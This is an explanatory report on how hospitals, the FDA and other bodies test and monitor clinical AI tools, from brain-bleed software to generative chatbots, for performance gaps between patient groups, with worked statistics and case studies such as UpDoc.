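In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It advises hospitals to find out whether developers tested a tool on patients like their own and to monitor tools more closely when they influence care more.

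The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation by ignoring it. It may still carry weight, because hospitals are used to preparing for Joint Commission inspections and because a lawyer could use it to argue about what counts as a reasonable effort under 92.210. The two organisations also promised practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. Confidential reporting could particularly help small patient groups. If 50 hospitals each reported two missed bleeds in Native American patients, someone could look for a pattern that no single hospital could see.

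The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. It also requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so a Texas hospital whose software missed twice as many bleeds in Black patients as in other patients would not break the ban unless someone had meant it to discriminate. English hospitals have a duty under the NHS safety standards to make their own risk assessments when they deploy a tool.

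### What the manufacturer has to monitor

Manufacturers of authorised devices must handle complaints, report serious harm and correct faults, but the FDA does not routinely require them to measure accuracy after the sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA encourages manufacturers to include a performance monitoring plan in their applications. The plan would describe how the manufacturer will collect data, detect a decline in performance, investigate the causes, release a correction and inform users.

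For most devices cleared through 510(k), such a plan is optional. The FDA can make monitoring compulsory in three ways:

- It can write monitoring into the special controls for a type of class II device.
- It can make monitoring a condition of approval for a class III device.
- Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a study of certain class II and III devices already on sale, for example when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

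Under these powers, the FDA would get results by patient group only if it asked for them. Even then, the manufacturer often lacks the necessary data, because image files seldom record ethnicity and the final diagnosis stays in the hospital's records.

Even without diagnoses, a company can monitor how often its software flags scans. If the software normally flags 15% of scans and suddenly flags 8% of those from one make of scanner, the company has a reason to investigate. But the share can also change because the patients have changed, and the company can't measure sensitivity without knowing which patients were ill.

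In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in the real world. It asked which measures companies and hospitals use, where the data come from, what triggers an investigation and how users' behaviour affects the results. Comments closed that December. The FDA stressed that it was not proposing a new policy, so the request gave manufacturers no new duties.

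### Why injury reports seldom reveal a gap

Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and must normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer.

This system depends on someone connecting an injury with the device. Suppose the brain bleed software really does find only 75% of bleeds in Native American patients, compared with 92% in white patients. In the example hospital, that means about two extra missed bleeds a year. In each case the scan waits in the ordinary queue, a radiologist finds the bleed an hour or two later, and the patient gets treatment. If the patient does badly, the bleed is the obvious explanation. The doctor may not know that the software analysed the scan.

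Racial differences in the software's misses would be hard to find even if doctors reported every miss. The reports often leave out the patient's race and do not show how many patients in each group the software assessed. Twenty reported misses in white patients and five in Black patients could mean equal performance or a gap in either direction.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

AI developers can correct a gap by retraining the model, but retraining can also create one. If the device has a predetermined change control plan, the retrained version may not need a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The process works as follows:

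1. The company describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on data from new scanners. The device must keep its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data it will collect, how it will retrain and test the model, the results the new version must achieve and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias, and explains how the protocol controls them.
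4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application and authorises it together with the device.
5. The company makes the change and runs the tests. If the new version meets the criteria, the company documents this and releases the update. If it does not, the company may not release it under the plan.

The acceptance criteria in the second step largely determine whether the plan protects each group. Suppose a company retrains its model mostly on patients from group A, then tests the old and new models on the same 1,000 patients with a disease, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

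| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 846 of 900 (94%) |
| Group B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Everyone | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 930 of 1,000 (93%) |

If the plan requires only that overall sensitivity does not fall, the company can release the new model without FDA review. Hospitals may then receive an update that the company truthfully describes as more accurate.

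A rule against any statistically significant fall in a subgroup might not stop it either. Suppose the new model misses eight patients in group B whom the old one found, and finds two whom the old one missed. This six-point fall in sensitivity is not significant at the usual 5% level, because its confidence interval runs from about 12 points worse to no change. A non-inferiority margin works better. The new model fails if the plan requires the company to show that sensitivity has fallen by no more than five points in any main group.

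The company could argue that the update should still go ahead because it finds 30 more patients overall. That is a serious argument if the disease is deadly and the company has no better model. But the company can often avoid this tradeoff by retraining the model on more patients from group B or adjusting the threshold. It could also submit the new model to the FDA in a separate application, where a reviewer could weigh the loss in group B against the overall gain.

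Hospitals can protect themselves by keeping the scans from their first test. Before accepting an update, the example hospital could run the new version on the scans of the same 720 bleeds and list every case where the two versions disagree. This takes much less work than the original test because the hospital already knows each patient's diagnosis and group. Over time, it should add recent scans so that the collection still represents its current patients.

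### Who should do the work

Manufacturers have good reasons to want hospitals to do much of the monitoring. The hospital records patients' diagnoses and ethnicity, chooses the tool's threshold, and manages the scanners and the staff who respond to alerts. A manufacturer cannot correct a clinic's habit of sending images late, and it should not collect identifiable records from hundreds of hospitals without a strong reason.

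Hospitals reply that they did not design the software and often cannot see how it works. According to Epstein Becker Green, one of the most common questions in the comments on 92.210 was why the burden should fall on hospitals and other purchasers of algorithms. Part of the reason is that Section 1557 applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, and many developers do not. In its response to the FDA's request for comment, the American Hospital Association asked for monitoring standards for vendors and warned that small and rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor the tools themselves. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that HHS officials said in June 2026 that the health sector wanted the department's help with evaluating AI tools. HHS finalised the removal of the model cards four months later.

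The hospitals have the better case on subgroups, because a manufacturer can pool data from many sites. One hospital sees 12 bleeds a year in Native American patients. If the same software runs in 300 hospitals that see an average of three such bleeds a year, the manufacturer could measure its sensitivity on 900 cases a year. Pooling would also avoid 300 separate tests, most of them too small to be informative. A company that sells software for use on all patients, and is paid for it each year, can reasonably bear the cost of this testing.

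But the manufacturer can do this only if hospitals send it the final diagnosis and the patient's group for each case, with names removed. Each hospital would still have to run the software silently, check for rejected scans and watch how its staff respond, because the manufacturer can't do these things from outside. The FDA could require the manufacturer's share of this work through special controls, starting with device types for which a later test or a specialist's report reliably establishes the diagnosis. Until it does, hospitals that buy the same product can ask for pooled subgroup reports in their contracts, and a group of 30 is more likely to get them than one rural hospital.

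## Testing generative AI tools

The brain bleed software receives a head scan and either flags it or doesn't, so a hospital can count its errors in each group of patients. Generative AI tools are much harder to check. Most that produce text run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A patient or doctor can ask such a tool almost anything, and it generates a new answer each time.

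### Why open-ended text strains device rules

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as doubting that test methods for bounded inputs and fixed outputs suit generative AI. A mammography tool has a narrow range of inputs, and a biopsy usually shows whether it was right, but a patient can describe a headache in thousands of ways, and several different replies may be medically sound. Testers therefore have to decide which replies count as errors before they can compare error rates between groups.

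A single language model can draft discharge letters, explain test results and suggest diagnoses. In slides on the regulatory difficulties, the FDA first lists the problem of defining a product's intended use, then device makers' lack of control over the models they build on. It also lists the diversity of test data. If the intended use is vague, it will be unclear which patient groups to test.

What a patient asks for can also change during a conversation. A patient with diabetes may begin by asking what a blood sugar reading means and end by asking how much insulin to take. The same software has then moved from giving information to giving advice that could put someone in hospital. Patients who need more messages to explain themselves, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, may reach that point through a sequence of messages that nobody tested.

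Many device makers rent a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, and the supplier can change it at any time. A predetermined change control plan covers changes the device maker decides on, which may not include a supplier's updates. One proposed safeguard is to run the same test every night and look for changes in the results. This would reveal a new gap between patient groups only if the test included enough cases from each group.

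### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, contains the agency's first detailed ideas for dealing with these problems. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also left open whether its current legal powers would cover the ideas. Companies are therefore not required to follow the paper, and following it does not guarantee that a reviewer will accept their evidence.

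Firm rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

The FDA would judge the risk of each generative function on two scales. One is what the function does, which ranges from giving neutral information, such as a heart risk score, through urging a particular action and acting under a clinician's supervision to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples:

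| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The higher a function is on the two scales, the more evidence the FDA would expect. A company could not lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that plainly directs the patient to act. The agency might treat an error as more serious if the user is a patient, because patients usually can't check the answer. It would assess whole, realistic conversations, which would address drift. It would count unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a chatbot that told everyone to go to the emergency department would not be considered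 safe.

Covington notes three gaps in this scheme. The FDA does not explain which generative tools are devices, so that still depends on the decision support criteria. It also does not specify how much testing each position requires or how the positions relate to the three device classes.

### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA modeled its approach to testing on how physicians train and qualify. Medical schools test doctors' knowledge and skills, then supervise them in increasingly realistic settings, without testing them on every patient they might meet. For a generative device, the equivalent of the written exam would be benchmarking, in which the manufacturer tests the finished product on large numbers of prepared cases. Testing the foundation model alone would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four areas.

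| Area | What the manufacturer would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within its purpose, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions, performance in subgroups |
| Acting through other software | Planning safely, noticing errors, asking a person before irreversible steps |

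The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks before testing, and people independent of the manufacturer and the model's supplier would mark the answers. The FDA suggests that another language model could mark them if it were equally independent. That would make large tests affordable. Innolitics, which has promoted the idea since 2024, describes experts marking 1,000 of 10,000 reports so that a model can learn to mark the rest.

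For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the experts would have marked only about ten reports. The marking model may also share the biases of the model it marks. If both learned from similar text to associate being gay with mental illness, the marking model could mark a needless psychiatric referral as correct. Experts should therefore mark extra answers for small groups and check how often the marking model's marks match theirs in each group.

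A good exam result doesn't show what happens with real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation, using one or more of five methods. In order of increasing rigour, they are:

1. running the device on past patients' real messages or records;
2. running it silently alongside normal care;
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its output in real cases;
5. a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

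Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the manufacturer could compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. Digital Health Insights asks whether a device should also be allowed to revise a first guess, as doctors are. Comparing a device with typical clinicians, or with current care in any form, would mean accepting existing inequalities.

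In a test on past patients, the manufacturer could add synthetic cases where real data are scarce. Real data are usually scarcest for small groups, so those groups' results could depend most on synthetic cases. The manufacturer should report how many real and synthetic cases each group's result is based on.

### What the subgroup test would contain

One of the ten elements, subgroup performance, covers demographic groups. It also covers dialects, accents and levels of literacy, which matter little for software that reads scans. A separate element on communication covers health literacy, meaning how well a patient can find, understand and use medical information.

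A company could start with a few hundred cases that represent the device's intended use, including emergencies and minor complaints. For each case, a panel of clinicians would decide what counts as good advice. The company would then prepare several versions of the patient's messages. For a typed tool, these could include fluent standard English, a regional dialect, a learner's English, and short messages with spelling mistakes. For a voice tool, people with different accents would read the same script aloud.

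Besides scoring whether the final advice was right, the company would need to count how often the tool told patients to wait when they needed urgent care, sent them to hospital unnecessarily, or refused to answer. A tool that asks fluent writers three useful follow-up questions and other patients none may still reach the right answer in an easy case but fail in a hard one. Correct advice is of little use to someone who can't understand it, so testers should ask readers with low literacy to explain in their own words what the tool told them to do.

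In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the FDA does not mention neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. An autistic patient who describes severe pain in flat, literal language might get less urgent advice from a tool that relies on emotional wording.

### Changing only the patient's identity or manner of speech

Changed-identity testing isolates the effect of one characteristic by sending the tool pairs of messages that differ only in that characteristic. For example, a patient writes: "I've had a tight feeling in my chest on the stairs since Monday. It stops when I rest." The panel decides that the patient should see a doctor the same day. The tester then sends the tool the same complaint as someone with limited English might write it: "Since Monday my chest tight when I go up stairs. I rest, it stop." To test for a difference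 by sex, the tester would add "I'm a 58-year-old man" to one copy of the fluent message and "I'm a 58-year-old woman" to another.

Suppose the tester does this with 400 different cases and gets these results:

| | Limited English: right advice | Limited English: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent English: right advice** | 340 | 32 |
| **Fluent English: wrong advice** | 12 | 16 |

The tool gave the right advice to 93% of the fluent messages and 88% of the others, a gap of five points (95% confidence interval about two to eight). The gap comes entirely from the 44 cases in which only one version got the right advice. The fluent version did so in 32 of them and the other version in 12. If the wording made no difference, those cases should have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

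Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the 44 disagreements would have occurred even if the wording had not changed. The tester should measure this variation by sending identical messages twice. If the answers to identical messages disagreed in 40 of 400 cases, the tool would have a serious consistency problem as well as a language problem.

A major advantage of this method is that a company can test a small population group on as many cases as a large one. The FDA's electrocardiogram example had only 15 ill Pacific Islanders, but a company testing a text tool can change a few words to describe the patient as a Pacific Islander in all 400 cases. Cost is therefore a weak reason for leaving small groups out of this test.

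But the test shows only how the tool reacts to a description. Real Pacific Islanders may have different illnesses, describe them differently or have shorter medical records, so a tool could treat every version of an invented case alike and still serve them badly. The tester also can't be sure that the invented wording resembles how people write. A company should therefore combine the method with messages from real patients and, for voice tools, recordings of real speakers.

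### What experiments have found

The largest experiment of this kind is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no demographic description, and the other 31 labelled the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or high-income. The researchers compared the models' more than 1.7 million answers with physicians' judgements and with each model's answers to the unlabelled cases.

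The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, while often recommending basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. Patients labelled as Black or homeless were more likely to be sent to urgent care or for invasive procedures. Testing only for missed care would not have revealed that last result, because the models were recommending more care, some of it unnecessary.

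With 1.7 million answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more than the p-values, and a sixfold difference is not trivial. But real patients seldom describe themselves with a label, and the study tested general models on set questions, without the safeguards a device maker might add.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT tested whether the way a patient's message is written affects a model's advice. They altered patients' messages in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant wording or dramatic language, or changing the patient's gender, and gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4. Some of the alterations imitated patients with limited English or health anxiety. The models recommended managing the problem at home about 7 to 9% more often when the messages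 were altered. They also made about 7% more errors for women, and differences remained when the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

A newer model may be no fairer than an older one. Omar and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5 after its release in August 2025 and reported no measurable improvement over the older GPT-4o (*New Model, Old Risks?*). OpenAI has released several models since then, and these results can't show how they behave. A hospital should ask for results from the exact model version in the product, tested with the product's own instructions and safeguards, because these can change the answers.

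### When a different answer is right

Some differences in advice are medically justified. A doctor who suspects appendicitis in a 30-year-old woman will usually order a pregnancy test before a CT scan. Older patients need different doses of some drugs. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed because they have nowhere to rest or store medicine, even if someone with a home could safely recover there. A model trained to ignore all such facts would give more equal advice, but the advice would sometimes be worse.

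The panel should therefore decide before the test which changes to the patient's details ought to affect the advice, and record the clinical reason for each decision. A higher income does not make a brain tumour more likely, so it is not a reason to order more scans. A patient with a sprained ankle does not need a psychiatric assessment just because they are gay.

Published guidelines help, but they are not always a safe standard. For years, American laboratories commonly used a formula that estimated kidney function differently for Black patients, until a national task force recommended a version without race in 2021. A language model trained on older textbooks could repeat the old adjustment and cite a source that looks respectable. For contested cases like this, the company should disclose which answer it counted as correct.

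### Master files for foundation models

A device maker can't easily explain a model's faults if the supplier won't disclose how it built the model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the supplier's permission. The file could describe the model's structure, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and its results by subgroup. It could also include the supplier's promise to give notice of updates.

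Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. This is the right division of work for bias testing, because a foundation model could perform equally well in all dialects while a speech program that the device maker added in front of it misrecognised speech in some of them.

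The FDA asks how to make the scheme useful when suppliers have little incentive to disclose anything. Because the file would be confidential, a hospital would not see the subgroup results in it unless the supplier also published them. Contracts may help device makers more in the short run. A device maker can pay to keep using one fixed version of a model, or require notice of a change so that it can rerun its subgroup tests first.

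### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its manufacturer monitored it more closely after sale. The manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift (changes in performance over time). The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

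Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model in one set of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as long as the device is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, so it has a commercial interest, but its argument has some merit for small patient groups. A premarket study of 2,000 conversations would include about 20 from a group that makes up 1% of patients, while a popular product might have 1,000 with that group every month.

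How the manufacturer samples those conversations determines whether anyone learns from them. Suppose the product has 100,000 conversations a month, 1% of them with the small group, and gives bad advice in 10% of that group's conversations and 4% of the rest. If clinicians review 500 conversations at random, about five will come from the small group, and there is a 59% chance that none of those five contains bad advice. If they instead review 300 conversations from that group, they should find bad advice in about 30, compared with 12 at the rate for other patients. But the manufacturer can draw that sample only if it knows which patients belong to the group, and many will not have told it.

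In the meantime, about 60 more patients in the group would get bad advice each month than if the tool worked as well for them as for other patients. They would carry most of the risk of the lighter premarket test. Nobody would have asked them whether they accept that risk, though they might if the tool gave them advice they could not otherwise get.

The trade also depends on the manufacturer doing what it agreed to do. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA would make manufacturers responsible for the monitoring, and cites a lawyer who expects the agency to rely on updates from companies. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to accept later evidence in place of evidence before sale. That caution is reasonable where the FDA has no binding condition to enforce, because a company has less reason to hurry once its product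 is on sale.

A sensible version of the trade would keep changed-identity tests before the tool is marketed, because they are cheap and expose no patients to harm. Monitoring could then cover what can't be learned from invented cases. The FDA would need to set how many conversations clinicians review from each main group, and what result would require the company to correct or withdraw the tool.

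### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received much conflicting advice when comments closed in October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Business groups mostly want predictable rules that add little to existing ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same position. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them. It also wants the FDA to drop the word "competency", which suggests a human-like general ability, and to test particular tasks instead, such as recognising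 when a patient needs urgent care. Testing particular tasks would also help detect problems in subgroups, since a general competence score could hide a failure in one task for one group.

The Chamber is less convincing when it argues that a tool should not count as riskier simply because patients use it. Patients differ widely in their ability to spot a mistake, and those with low health literacy have the least protection when no clinician checks the answer. The Chamber is right, though, that information for a later appointment is safer than an instruction to change a dose today.

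Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, had already opposed new monitoring rules in the FDA's 2025 consultation on monitoring AI devices. The technology trade group CTA, writing before the discussion paper, asked the FDA to first assess whether existing oversight was enough, though it named bias and drift among the features that might need adapted rules.

Hospitals and doctors want developers to evaluate their own tools, and provider groups consider them best equipped to do so, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on the last day for comments, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). 24x7 Magazine reports that in the earlier consultation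 the association asked the FDA to change injury reporting to capture problems such as unstable algorithms. The American Medical Association (AMA) also favours risk-based oversight.

Patients who wrote to the FDA in 2025 asked for transparent monitoring. The consumer group Public Citizen had gone further at an FDA meeting in November 2024, urging the agency to write special controls for generative devices that would require strong monitoring and notices to users. Of these proposals, only this one would clearly make monitoring binding for a whole type of device. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterward, but does not write such controls, hospitals and patients could be left with only a promise of the later evidence.

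### What the FDA has already cleared

While the FDA considers these comments, companies must rely on precedents. The most discussed is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. According to McGuireWoods, the company announced it in June 2026 as the first software device to use patient-facing language models. But the FDA's public documents on UpDoc don't mention a language model, and MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

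Both accounts make some sense given what the software does. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. Separate software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* supports this interpretation by citing the company's patent, in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed clinical algorithm determines the dose.

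This design made it possible to compare UpDoc with an older product, the d-Nav System, which also calculates insulin doses but takes readings by keypad or from a glucose meter. According to the FDA, UpDoc limits each dose change to 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The company did no clinical testing. It submitted software tests, security tests and a usability study whose participants had varying experience with technology and with managing diabetes. The public documents don't give the number of participants or any results by age, language or accent.

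Fixed dosing rules remove much of the risk that a language model will generate an unfounded dose, but they can't correct a number that the app transcribes wrongly. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 70, below a target range of 80 to 130, and the app transcribes the spoken reading as 170. The rules would treat a low reading as a high one and could move the dose in the wrong direction. The limit on dose changes would reduce the harm, and a patient can avoid the problem by typing the reading or connecting a meter. For patients who prefer to speak, the most useful subgroup result would be how often the app records the wrong number for each accent.

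UpDoc's change control plan also lets the company add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to the app and its instructions without a new application. Each update must pass every automated software test and leave the dosing logic unchanged, and the company must run usability tests where the risk justifies them. The published criteria do not require that Spanish or Mandarin speakers understand their instructions as well as English speakers do. A clinic that wants to offer the app in Spanish should ask UpDoc how many Spanish speakers have tested it and how many of them took the right dose.
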